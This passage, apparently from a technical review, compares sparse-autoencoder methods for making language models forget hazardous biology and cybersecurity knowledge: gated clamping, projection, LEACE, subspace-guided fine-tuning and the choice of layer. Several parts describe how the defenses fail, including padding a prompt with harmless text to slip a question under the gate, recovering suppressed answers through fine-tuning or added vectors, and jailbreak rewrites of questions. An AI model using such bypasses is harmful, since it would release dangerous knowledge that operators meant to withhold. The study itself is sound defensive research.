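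An accuracy of 29.64% is close to guessing, whereas a strong token-level clamp can push a model towards a particular wrong answer. The difference may be because DSG clamps every token of a flagged question, so it cannot single out the correct option as the token-level clamp did in the bat question.

To measure how much the gate contributes, Muhamed and colleagues compared static clamping, which acts wherever a feature fires, with DSG's dynamic clamping at strengths (c) from 10 to 500. Dynamic clamping removed at least as much knowledge as static clamping, and it kept MMLU accuracy above 99% even at strengths where static clamping lowered it. With 10 or 20 features, most of the removal happened by c = 25, and increasing c to 500 did little further harm. With 30 features, MMLU accuracy began to fall at the higher strengths.

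The gate therefore greatly reduces the side effects of a strong clamp. Removal improved too, but the reason is less clear because dynamic clamping also edits tokens where the features are inactive. A version that used the gate but clamped only active features would show how much of the improvement comes from each change.

### How the threshold trades misses for false alarms

A gate can miss a text on the target topic or raise a false alarm on a harmless one. Suppose at least one chosen feature is active on 5% of tokens in ordinary text and 20% of tokens in biology text, independently at each token, and every question is 40 tokens long. Suppose also that the model answers every question correctly when the clamp is off and guesses among four options when it is on. The threshold then has these effects:

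| Threshold for ρ | False alarms | Misses | Biology accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 0.8% | 25.6% | 75.8% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 7.6% | 30.7% | 96.4% |
| 15% | 0.3% | 29% | 46.4% | 99.7% |

The 95th-percentile rule would choose a threshold of roughly 10% here. Raising it to 15% nearly eliminates the damage to performance on ordinary questions, but the model then answers almost half of the biology questions correctly. A stronger clamp would not help, because the clamp never acts on questions that fall below the threshold.

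The same arithmetic gives rough estimates of DSG's error rates. If the model guessed on every flagged question, 29.64% accuracy on biology would mean about 6% of the questions fell below the threshold. DSG's MMLU accuracy of 99.34%, or two errors in 305 questions, would mean it flagged about 1% of the MMLU questions. Muhamed and colleagues found that percentiles between 90 and 95 worked best. Higher ones let more biology questions through, and lower ones did more damage.

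The 5% false-alarm rate applies only to text like the retain set, here Wikipedia articles. The rate on MMLU was lower, but it could have been much higher, because the distribution of ρ differs noticeably between Wikipedia and MMLU. The four MMLU subjects tested also did not include biology, and a textbook chapter on harmless virology would be much more likely to set off the gate than a question about US history.

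Muhamed and colleagues also tried DSG on a harder problem, with forget and retain sets drawn from the same collection of BBC news articles. They fine-tuned the model on the articles, then tested whether DSG could make it forget only some of them. The model's score on questions about the forget articles fell from 29.51 to 0.44, while its score on the retain set fell only from 26.78 to 25.65. But a measure of how closely the model reproduced the text of the forget articles fell only from 21.15 to 11.80. DSG can evidently separate quite similar texts, but a model that no longer answers questions about a text may still reproduce parts of it.

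### Text that slips under the threshold

A gate based on the share of active tokens is less reliable on short texts, because the share varies more by chance when there are fewer tokens. In the example, shortening each question from 40 to 20 tokens while keeping the threshold at 10% increases misses from 7.6% to 21% and false alarms from 4.8% to 7.5%.

Long texts have a different problem: harmless text can dilute a short dangerous passage. If someone places a 40-token biology question inside 1,960 tokens of ordinary text, the expected share of active tokens is only 5.3%. The gate would almost certainly miss the question, and the model would answer with its knowledge intact. Muhamed and colleagues prove that their gate covers as many target texts as the ungated clamp only if every target text with any active tokens has a share above the threshold. Padding a prompt with harmless text can violate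 that condition.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind encountered the same dilution problem when building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), they replaced averages over the whole text with maxima. One probe uses the highest-scoring individual tokens, and another uses the highest-scoring window of ten tokens. A similar change to DSG would make padding less effective, but a long harmless text contains more windows that could set off a false alarm.

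A gate can also run while the model generates text, when it has to respond to a gradual change of topic. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, compared gates that steer the same share of tokens. One looks only at the current token, so it cannot distinguish a brief lapse from a sustained drift. Another keeps a running average of the error eₜ, which measures how far the activation at token t falls short of the desired behavior:

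ēₜ = (1 − β)ēₜ₋₁ + βeₜ

probability of steering at token t = p₀ + κ₁eₜ + κ₂ēₜ, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here β sets how quickly old errors fade, p₀ sets the base rate, and κ₁ and κ₂ set how strongly the gate responds to the current error and the running average. Both gates changed behavior more than the tested alternatives did, and the gate with memory had the largest advantage when it could steer only a small share of tokens. The experiments studied goals such as reducing toxicity, so the benefit of memory for a gate that protects specific knowledge is uncertain.

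A more flexible approach is to train the gate. In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li and colleagues train a linear classifier on three statistics for each SAE feature, which are the share of tokens at which it is active, its highest activation, and its highest activation in the first 64 tokens of the response. When the classifier fires, the model replies "I don't know". They prove two simple bounds:

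average leakage in the outputs ≤ miss rate × worst possible leakage

average damage ≤ false-alarm rate × worst possible damage

The first bound assumes that the replacement reply leaks nothing, so how well the removal works depends entirely on the classifier. The method reduced accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions to 0.00% in both models tested, while MMLU accuracy fell by 0.50 and 1.36 percentage points. The zero is less impressive than it looks because a reply of "I don't know" never counts as correct, and the unedited models scored only about 32% to 33%, so they had little knowledge to lose. Still, the result shows that the classifier flagged almost every question the models would have answered correctly.

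Li and colleagues traced some of the false alarms to features for answer style, such as opening with "The correct answer is". This phrasing was common in the forget examples, so the classifier had learned to associate it with cybersecurity. Because the gate is built from an SAE, a researcher can catch such mistakes by reading the features behind each alarm.

### What remains after a gated clamp

A gate changes neither the model's weights nor the activations of texts below the threshold. In flagged texts, DSG edits the same kind of feature as the ungated clamp, so any information in other features or in the reconstruction error remains. With an ungated biology clamp active, Cui and colleagues restored 90 of 91 suppressed answers by adding a small vector to the edited activation. However, they optimised each vector to produce the correct answer, so some of the information may have come from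 the vector.

DSG clamps every token of a flagged text, so the shift in activations no longer reveals where in the text a feature fired. But DSG doesn't shift tokens in unflagged texts, so a refitted probe could detect from any single token, even "the", that the gate had flagged the text. A gated clamp can therefore make the topic easier to read from the activations while removing it from the outputs.

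Anyone with access to the weights can simply run the model without the clamp. Muhamed and colleagues therefore consider a provider that lets customers fine-tune a model but keeps control of DSG. They fine-tuned gemma-2-2b-it on the WMDP-Bio test questions for ten epochs, or passes through the data, and measured how quickly accuracy recovered:

| Protection | WMDP-Bio accuracy during fine-tuning |
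|---|---|
| RMU alone | Rises quickly, eventually above that of the fine-tuned base model |
| DSG only when answering | Rises slowly |
| DSG only during fine-tuning | Near chance for about six epochs, then rises |
| DSG during both | Near chance until about epoch seven, then rises |
| RMU, with DSG when answering | Near chance throughout |

DSG slows recovery during fine-tuning because a clamped feature has a constant value, so training cannot adjust the model through it. The model has to learn to use other features or the reconstruction error instead. However, MMLU accuracy fell moderately in the later epochs when DSG was active during fine-tuning. The result also depends on the learning rate. At a tenth of the original rate, accuracy hardly changed under any configuration.

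The test measures how well DSG resists retraining, but it is a poor measure of how much knowledge was left. Muhamed and colleagues trained on the same questions they tested on, so the model could have learned the answers from scratch. A researcher could distinguish new learning from leftover knowledge by fine-tuning on some biology questions and testing on others that depend on different facts. If accuracy on the second group also recovered, the model would probably be using knowledge it had before the fine-tuning.

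## Projecting decoder directions out of the activations

Zeroing, clamping and gating all depend on the encoder, so they miss the target wherever the encoder fails to detect it. Projection avoids this because it deletes everything along a feature's decoder direction d at every token. If d has length 1, the edit is

h′ = h − (h · d)d

In the worked example, the on-topic activation was h = (4.7, 1.6) and the target feature's direction was d₁ = (1, 0), so projection gives (0, 1.6). The off-topic token's component along d₁ also goes to 0, from −0.1. Zeroing feature 1 left a gap of 1.8 between the two tokens along d₁, and clamping it to −20 widened the gap to 18.2. Projection leaves no gap, so this direction gives a probe no information.

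Projection also removes part of feature 2's contribution, 2d₂ = (1.2, 1.6). The 1.2 is lost because d₂ overlaps with d₁. *Hidden not Deleted* gives the general rule that if a feature's direction has a cosine of ρ with d, projecting out d leaves 1 − ρ² of the feature's squared length. Feature 2, with ρ = 0.6, keeps 64%. A feature with ρ = 0.1 keeps 99%, and one that points opposite to d loses everything.

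### Several directions at once

A topic usually has many features. To project out several of them, a researcher puts their decoder directions into the columns of a matrix D and computes

h′ = h − D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀh

Here Dᵀh lists how much of h lies along each direction, and (DᵀD)⁻¹ corrects for the overlap between directions. If the directions are all perpendicular, no correction is needed, and the projection subtracts h's component along each one.

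Subtracting the component along each direction separately gives the wrong result when the directions overlap. In the example, h has components of 4.7 along d₁ and 4.1 along d₂, each of which includes part of the other feature. Subtracting both from h removes the shared part twice and gives (−2.46, −1.68). Subtracting the d₁ component first and then remeasuring along d₂ gives (−0.77, 0.58), which is closer to zero, but the second subtraction reintroduces a component of −0.77 along d₁. The matrix formula instead subtracts 3.5d₁ and 2d₂, where 3.5 is feature 1's activation of 3 plus 0.5 from the error. This correctly leaves (0, 0), because the two directions span the example's two dimensions.

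Researchers often use a QR decomposition, which replaces the columns of D with perpendicular directions that span the same subspace. This is more stable when two decoder directions nearly coincide, but the subspace still includes the direction in which they differ. That direction may have nothing to do with the target, and projection removes it as completely as the direction they share.

Each added direction also increases the side effects. Projecting out 50 of 768 dimensions removes an average of 6.5% of the squared length of a randomly oriented vector, and more from features that resemble the target, such as those for ordinary biology.

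### What projection removes that zeroing leaves

Zeroing feature i subtracts fᵢ along dᵢ. By the equation for h, projecting out the same direction subtracts

dᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σⱼ fⱼ(dⱼ · dᵢ) + b · dᵢ + ε · dᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other features. A researcher can also leave the average amount along dᵢ in place, which is the same at every token and so gives probes nothing to use. This usually disturbs the model less.

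The error term ε matters when the encoder misses weak activations. Suppose an SAE's encoder outputs zero for activations below 1, and a token contains 0.8 of the target feature. The 0.8 then ends up in ε, where zeroing the feature has no effect on it but projection removes all of it. Such cases could be common. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined features that had stopped firing and found that about 80% had encoder values close to zero, with only a few clearly negative. Some of those features may have been absent, but others may have been present just below the cut-off.

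Projection also helps with absorption. In the earlier example, the Detroit feature had absorbed the concept of a US city. Projecting out the general US city feature's direction also removes that direction from what the Detroit feature adds to the activations. But a probe could still learn that the rest of the Detroit direction indicates a US city.

Projection's main limit is that it deletes only the chosen directions, and a model can represent the target in others, such as the second coordinate in the worked example. Jiang's refitted probes recovered nearly everything for the same reason.

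Projection acts on every token, so it also changes activations on text unrelated to the target. Applying it only where the feature fires would avoid much of this damage, but would again leave the direction in place on tokens where the encoder fails to detect the feature.

SAEs with less overlap between features would reduce the side effects. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes SAEs trained with a penalty that pushes features towards right angles with each other. In Llama 3.2 1B, edits using SAEs trained with the two strongest penalties removed significantly more of the targeted first names than edits using SAEs trained with little or no penalty. However, one heavily penalised SAE used only about two thirds as many features as an unpenalised one.

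### What a linear guarantee requires

A researcher may want to guarantee that no linear probe can recover the target. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when this is possible. They prove that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. For a yes-or-no attribute, let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations with and without it, and let

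δ = μ₁ − μ₀

A linear edit gives the guarantee only if it maps δ to zero, so projecting out the columns of D works only if δ lies entirely in their span. A researcher can check this without training a probe by applying the same projection to δ and measuring how much is left.

Suppose the two tokens in the example are typical of on-topic and off-topic text, so that δ = (4.8, 1.6). This is only 18 degrees from d₁, but projecting out d₁ still leaves (0, 1.6), which is 32% of δ's length. How well a probe could use the remainder depends on how much the activations vary in that direction for other reasons.

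A decoder direction will rarely match δ exactly, because it describes what one feature adds when it fires, whereas δ combines the average differences between the groups in every feature and in the reconstruction error. The two would match only if a single feature accounted for the whole difference.

Many edits can turn δ into zero. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the one that changes the activations least on average. For a yes-or-no attribute, its formula reduces to

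h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. LEACE subtracts along δ, but measures how much to subtract with Σ⁻¹δ, which gives less weight to directions with a lot of unrelated variation. A standard linear classifier, linear discriminant analysis, uses the same vector. The direction a probe finds can therefore differ from both d and δ, which is why deleting it need not remove the attribute. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that the usual way of deleting a steering direction is a special case of LEACE, valid when the activations have mean zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations.

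LEACE needs to remove very few dimensions. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from a layer of BERT by removing 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 and still left the tags partly readable.

### Where the guarantee stops

Belrose and colleagues also erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. The accuracy of gender probes fell to chance, while that of an existing profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The classifier's gender gap, the typical difference between men and women in how often it identified their profession correctly, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

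This may have happened because the guarantee covers men and women overall, not within each profession. The two groups' average activations can match overall but still differ among nurses and, in the opposite direction, among surgeons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this overall guarantee from a stricter one that holds within each class of the main task.

The guarantee also concerns average loss, not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that groups with equal means can still differ in how a linear score ranks their members. Suppose off-topic tokens always have the value 0 along some direction, while on-topic tokens have −1 in 80% of cases and 4 in the other 20%. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression on this direction can't achieve a lower average loss than a constant prediction. Yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies 90% of tokens correctly if the groups are equally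 large. SAE features are off at most tokens and occasionally large, so such skewed distributions are plausible.

A nonlinear probe may recover even more. Belrose and colleagues suspect that it is infeasible to block every such probe without badly damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

### Projection and zeroing on the same features

The closest comparison comes from image embeddings. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to remove gender from the embeddings of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They chose 16 features from an SAE with 16,384, and either zeroed them while keeping the reconstruction error, projected out their decoder directions or projected out their encoder vectors. They then retrieved 500 images per query and compared the gender balance with that of the whole dataset. In the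 table, 0 means that the two balances match:

| Dataset and selection method | No edit | Zeroing | Decoder projection | Encoder projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, similarity to text such as "a photo of a male" | 0.114 | 0.101 | 0.096 | 0.165 |
| CelebA, weights in a gender probe | 0.114 | 0.260 | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| CelebA, difference between men and women | 0.114 | 0.061 | 0.067 | 0.035 |
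| FairFace, weights in a gender probe | 0.130 | 0.057 | 0.105 | 0.042 |

Zeroing and decoder projection each did better in two of the four comparisons. The largest difference, in the second row, is the least certain, because the zeroing result had a margin of error of 0.154.

Projection had a clearer advantage in side effects. With the features from the third row, Bărbălau and colleagues tested how well the embeddings still predicted hair colour in the worst-served group. The AUROC was 0.755 without an edit, 0.652 after decoder projection and 0.528 after zeroing, which is close to guessing. It is unclear why zeroing did so much more harm, since it removes less of each embedding along the chosen directions.

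They reduced the damage further by combining the 16 features into one direction before projecting. They argue that a feature for women represents "human" as well as "female", so deleting it also removes traits that both genders share. Giving the male and female features opposite weights cancels the shared part. With the combined decoder direction, the hair-colour score recovered to 0.752, but the imbalance rose from 0.067 to 0.099.

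Encoder projection had the best score in three of the four rows, but the experiment did not include a refitted gender probe, and the worked example gives reason to expect leakage. Projecting out the encoder vector e₁ in that example turns h into 4.1d₂. Feature 1 is then off, and feature 2 has an activation of 4.1, about twice its original value. Much of the target remains along d₂, where a new probe could find it. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) also projects out encoder vectors, because they belong to the same space as the edited activation, but in an ordinary SAE the decoder directions do too. The choice between encoder and decoder vectors should matter less in Gemma 2, because each feature's two vectors are closely aligned.

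A literature search turned up no study that compares projection with zeroing or clamping on the same SAE features of a language model. Two experiments on small autoencoders come closest. In *Hidden not Deleted*, networks compressed 16 inputs into four dimensions and represented inputs A and B in opposite directions. Projecting out B's direction reduced detection of B in the output to chance, but more than doubled the error in A, from 0.020 to 0.046. LEACE did almost the same damage. Zeroing the output for B did not harm the other outputs, but it left the hidden layer unchanged, and a linear probe there still detected B with an AUROC of 0.867.

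In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained colour autoencoders to represent red along a chosen dimension. Of the seven colours they list, projecting that dimension out damaged only red. Permanently zeroing the dimension's weights damaged cyan as much as red. This did not happen in a new model that they trained to keep other colours out of the dimension.

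### Using SAE subspaces to guide fine-tuning

Projection can also guide changes to a model's weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, used SAE directions to fine-tune gemma-2-2b-it so that it would lose its knowledge of cybersecurity. Their method works as follows:

1. Rank the features at layer 3 as in DSG, using their squared activations on the forget and retain sets.
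2. Take the decoder directions of the highest-ranked features and use a QR decomposition to find a basis U for the "relevant" subspace.
3. Do the same with the features that respond least to the forget set, which gives a basis V for the "irrelevant" subspace.
4. Project a random vector into the irrelevant subspace and scale it to a fixed length, giving a target vector t.
5. Fine-tune part of the weights in layers 1 to 3 to minimise the loss below.

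loss = ‖h_new − t‖² on the forget set + α‖h_new − h_old‖² on the retain set + λ Σ ‖(I − UUᵀ)(p − p₀)‖²

Here p stands for the weights being trained and p₀ for their original values. The first two terms are those of RMU, except that t must lie in the irrelevant subspace. The third term penalises weight changes outside the relevant subspace. After training, the model runs without an SAE or any runtime edits.

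Wang and colleagues compared the method with RMU and with a simple SAE edit that adds −200 times one cybersecurity feature's decoder direction to the activations. Besides MMLU, they used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Method | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 37.59% | 56.83% | 49.20% | 43.75% |
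| RMU | 27.13% | 56.00% | 47.12% | 39.80% |
| One SAE feature | 29.94% | 35.79% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Subspace method | 23.91% | 55.55% | 48.47% | 42.08% |

The subspace method removed slightly more than RMU and kept slightly more of the model's other abilities. Wang and colleagues report a 2.88% advantage in those other abilities, but the three scores in the table average only 1.1 points higher. The advantage in removal is also modest, as both methods end close to the 25% expected from guessing, and with about 2,000 questions each score has a standard error of about one point. The SAE edit is a weak baseline because it shifts the activations whatever the text is about, which probably explains the zeros.

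Wang and colleagues also rewrote the questions as jailbreaks, for example by placing them in a story or asking the model to play a professor. The model with the SAE edit answered 33% to 42% of these correctly, and the subspace model answered at most 25%. These results are evidence about leakage in the outputs, but Wang and colleagues did not probe the activations.

A QR decomposition makes directions perpendicular within each subspace, but not between the relevant and irrelevant subspaces. The irrelevant subspace therefore need not be orthogonal to every direction relevant to the forget topic, although Wang and colleagues describe it that way. They used 1,024 features to build the subspaces, and the residual stream of gemma-2-2b-it has 2,304 dimensions. If each subspace had 1,024 dimensions and they were randomly oriented, a vector in one would have about 44% of its squared length in the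 other. The relevant subspace must also cover much more than cybersecurity, since even the 20 highest-ranked features include ones for national security and technology in general.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Researchers can also use these edits to stop a model from learning to rely on a concept. If they project out d on every forward pass during fine-tuning, the later layers receive nothing along d, and the gradient that flows back through the edit has no component along d either. The model has to learn the task in some other way. After fine-tuning, the researchers can remove the edit and use the model as usual.

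*Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation* applies this idea with SAE features. In one task, gender was spuriously correlated with the correct answer in the training data, and in the other, the model had to answer the intended question and ignore others. Ablating the features for the unwanted concept led the model to learn the intended rule in 13 of 17 cases across the two tasks, significantly more than ablating random features. This result concerns what the model learned to use, and gender could still have been readable from its activations.

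The full version of the method, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), has also been used against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it behave badly elsewhere. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) lists CAFT's results for a 32-billion-parameter model. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. Removing SAE directions during training reduced this to 2.4%, and removing principal components reduced it to 0.5%. Performance on the coding task fell from 93.9% to 87.3% with SAE directions removed and to 84.8% with principal components removed.

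Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that the concept may have legitimate uses in the model, so deleting it can harm the task. They instead remove the unwanted direction from the weight updates and leave the activations unchanged. When they used a direction found from labelled examples, misaligned answers fell to 0.6% after one pass through the training data but rose to 3.3% after two. They attribute the rise to the model learning the same behavior through new directions. When they used a direction extracted from the weight changes of an ordinary fine-tuning run, the rate was still 0.0% after three passes.

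They also compared projecting out the same direction during training with doing so only at inference, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model they trained on bad medical advice. Projection during training reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 1.3%, while projection at inference reduced them to 0.3%. But projection at inference also made the model refuse 65 of 800 questions and roughly halved its score on the task it had been trained for.

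Projection during training can leave traces in the activations too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested whether applying CAFT at the middle layer of several models would hide the subject of their fine-tuning data. CAFT modestly weakened the traces, but much of the signal persisted in every model.

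## Choosing a single layer

Zeroing, clamping and projection are all applied at a particular layer, and most removal studies fixed that layer before comparing anything else. The choice limits what an edit can do, because the earlier layers have already run and the edit can affect only the later ones.

### What an edit can reach at each depth

The residual stream after the last layer is the stream at the edited layer plus whatever the later layers add:

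h_last = h_edited + m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ

Here n is the number of remaining layers, and m₁ to mₙ are their outputs. Adding a vector to h_edited adds that vector to the sum and also changes each later layer's output by changing its input. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25, so an edit after layer 3 can change the outputs of 22 layers, while an edit after layer 25 can change none.

An edit at an early layer affects the most later layers, but the feature a researcher wants may not exist there yet. The first layers have mostly processed single words and short phrases, so their features tend to represent words rather than topics. Bau Lab's *Machine Unlearning Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a course project on making Gemma-2-2B forget Harry Potter, selected 439 features at layer 0. One fires on sports tournaments, perhaps because of Quidditch, another on academic staff and another on mirrors.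 Switching these features off also removes information that the model uses for ordinary English text.

An early layer can also hold an attribute in a form that no single direction captures. Jiang found that at the first layer of a small Mamba model trained on nested brackets, a nonlinear probe was 6 percentage points more accurate than a linear one. The difference had almost vanished by the second layer.

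Late features are often clearer, but by then the model has done most of its work. After the last layer, it only has to score each possible next token by comparing h_last with a vector u for that token. Leaving aside a final normalisation, changing a last-layer feature from f to f′ has this effect:

change in the token's score = (f′ − f)(u · d)

Suppose f = 10 and u · d = 0.3 for the word "Hogwarts". Zeroing the feature lowers the word's score by 3, which divides its odds by about 20, so a probability of 90% falls to 31%. The model has still computed which school the text is about, and a probe one layer earlier could read it. Liu and Deng found that decoder vectors in Llama-3.1-8B line up with groups of words mostly in the later layers, which is consistent with this example.

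A late edit can also miss information that the model has already moved to another token. In a multiple-choice question, the model produces the answer letter at the last token of the prompt. Clamping a feature on the word "virus" after the last layer cannot change that letter, because no attention heads remain to carry the change to the last token. Only an edit at the last token itself could change the letter, and a biology feature may not be active there. A last-layer edit could therefore stop a model from writing about viruses without lowering its WMDP-Bio score.

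The argument for a middle layer is that the topic has formed by then but the model has not finished using it. Where that happens depends on the target and the model. Jiang probed Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B without training them on the bracket tasks. In Pythia, the probes read nesting depth best at layer 3 of 24 and the type of the innermost open bracket best at layer 7. In Mamba, the best layers were 24 and 27 of 49. Each figure comes from only two runs, but choosing the middle layer would have missed both best layers in Pythia.

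An attribute can also become important to a model at a much later layer on one task than on another. On the bracket task, from the second layer onwards, deleting the probe's directions from a fine-tuned Pythia-160M did clearly more damage than deleting random ones. On Parity, in the first ten of the model's twelve layers, deleting the probe's direction did no more damage than deleting a random one.

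### Layers used in the removal studies

| Study | Model | Layer | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues | gemma-2b-it (18 layers) | 9 | Activation patching on some of the questions |
| Farrell and colleagues | gemma-2-2b-it (26 layers) | 3 | None |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | gemma-2-2b (26 layers) | 7 | None |
| Muhamed and colleagues | gemma-2-2b-it (26 layers) | 3 | None |
| Wang and colleagues | gemma-2-2b-it (26 layers) | 3 | A comparison of six layers |

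Only Wang and colleagues report a sweep over layers. Farrell and colleagues trained SAEs at several layers of gemma-2b-it but give results for just one. Muhamed and colleagues used layer 3 for all 48 settings of their method on WMDP, and Khoriaty and colleagues leave finding the best layer to future work. The results for clamping and gating therefore each come from a single layer, and another layer might have given better or worse results.

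Farrell and colleagues ran RMU at layers 3, 7 and 11 of gemma-2-2b-it but ran their own SAE edit only at layer 3. Because they tried more layers for RMU, the comparison may understate what SAE edits can do.

Activation patching, which Farrell and colleagues used to choose layer 9, means running a model on two versions of a text and copying activations at one place from one run into the other. If the answer changes accordingly, those activations carry information that the answer depends on. Patching is a sensible way to find candidate layers, but it can't establish that an edit there will remove anything. Jiang patched one token's activation in a fine-tuned Mamba-130M on the bracket task. Patching just before the last layer recovered 98% of the difference between the two answers. Patching after the last layer necessarily recovered all of it, because no layers were left to run. Yet deleting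 the probe's direction there reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by less than 1%.

A researcher also has to choose where within the layer to remove features. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, zeroed features at three places in Gemma 2 2B and tested the model on simple factual prompts. The probability of the right answer fell by a relative 85% for features of the residual stream at the end of a layer, 73% for features inside the MLP block and 42% for features of the stream just after attention. They took features from all layers together, so the result supports editing the stream at the end of a layer but does not show which layer to choose.

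### Two attempts to forget Harry Potter

Besides the Bau Lab project, another course project varied the layer in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers zeroed a single feature at layer 3, 20 or 25. They found the features by searching for "Harry Potter" in Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features. GPT-4 wrote more than 1,000 prompts that hint at the books, the model continued each one for up to 50 tokens, and GPT-4 graded how much knowledge of the books the continuation revealed. In the table, familiarity is the average grade on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other columns give the added loss on ordinary text:

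| Edit | Familiarity | Web pages | The Pile (mixed text) | Wikipedia | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.177 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 3 | 0.010 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Layer 20 | 0.008 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 1.04 | 0.27 |
| Layer 25 | 0.012 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

The researchers concluded that the choice of layer hardly affects removal and that edits at earlier layers do more damage. The first conclusion is weak because familiarity was low to begin with and all three edits pushed it almost to zero, where the test can't distinguish between them. With about 1,000 prompts, the difference between 0.008 and 0.012 equals about four replies with full marks. The second conclusion holds for web pages and the Pile, but on Wikipedia the edit at layer 20 did the most damage.

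The losses also look too large to come from zeroing one feature. They are close to what dropping the SAE's reconstruction error adds in this model, so the project probably dropped it. If so, its losses mostly reflect how well each layer's SAE reconstructs. A run with the SAE attached and no feature zeroed would have settled this, but the project did not include one. A run that zeroed a random feature would also have shown how much of the fall in familiarity came from general damage to the model.

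The layer 25 result still shows a limitation of the familiarity test. No layer runs after that edit, so it could only change which words the model produced, yet familiarity fell by 93%. A model could therefore score low because it names fewer characters and places, even if it has kept everything it knew about them.

Bau Lab zeroed larger groups of features at layers 0, 12 and 25. The project measured perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, on the first Harry Potter book and on Wikipedia text without references to Harry Potter:

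| Edit | Features zeroed | Wikipedia | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.4 | 26.9 |
| Layer 0 | 439 | 284.0 (×15.5) | 243.6 (×9.0) |
| Layer 12 | 180 | 54.1 (×2.9) | 137.6 (×5.1) |
| Layer 25 | 200 | 39.2 (×2.1) | 46.5 (×1.7) |

Layer 12 was the only layer where the edit hurt predictions of the Harry Potter text more than predictions of ordinary text. This is some evidence for choosing a middle layer, though perplexity on ordinary text still nearly tripled. The edit at layer 12 also did not remove the knowledge. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model still replied that he is a fictional character in novels by a British author, and then repeated itself. With the edit at layer 0, it produced only formatting code.

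Several differences besides depth could explain the ranking. The layers had different numbers of features, and the edit replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which dropped the reconstruction error at every layer. The write-up also describes the perplexities without an edit as typical values for the model, so the ratios are rough.

The project may also have edited the wrong vector. Its SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for the Gemma 2 models, and were trained on the residual stream after each layer. But according to the write-up, the edit acted on the stream before the layer. At layer 0, that would mean applying the SAE to raw word embeddings, which it wasn't trained on, and this alone might explain the collapse.

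### A sweep that measured only removal

Wang and colleagues criticize earlier studies for picking a layer without enough evidence, and their own selection is more systematic. They tested layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23. At each layer, they took the 10, 50 or 100 features that fired most often on the cybersecurity forget set, pushed the activations along those features' decoder directions, and measured accuracy on WMDP-Cyber. Accuracy fell most at layer 3, and the effect shrank with depth, so they used layer 3 for the rest of their experiments.

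They did not report the damage at each layer, so the ranking is hard to interpret. An edit that breaks the model also lowers its WMDP-Cyber score, and an early edit has more layers to disrupt. A low score at an early layer may therefore reflect general damage, as their later results at layer 3 suggest. Pushing against a single feature there with a strength of 500 lowered accuracy to 27.13% on WMDP-Cyber and to 25.07% on MMLU, which is about what guessing would give.

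The size of the push may also have favoured the early layers. Residual stream vectors usually grow longer with depth as each layer adds its output, so a push of fixed length is a smaller share of the activation at layer 23 than at layer 3. The unedited model also scored only about 13 points above guessing on WMDP-Cyber, which leaves little room for the layers to differ. Layer 3 may still be the best of the six, but the sweep mainly shows that the model's answers are more sensitive to a push there.

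### Where an attribute is readable and where deleting it hurts

A cheaper approach would be to fit a probe at every layer and edit where it reads the target best. Jiang tested how well this works by deleting the probe's own direction at each layer of three fine-tuned models. On the bracket task, the most damaging layer came well before the one with the highest probe accuracy. The losses are relative to above-chance accuracy:

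| Model | Layer with the best probe | Loss from deleting there | Most damaging layer | Loss from deleting there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (layers 0–11) | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M (layers 0–23) | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M (layers 0–23) | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

The probes in the second column were all about 99% accurate. Editing Mamba-130M at its most readable layer had almost no effect, while the same kind of edit four layers earlier removed nearly half of the model's above-chance accuracy.

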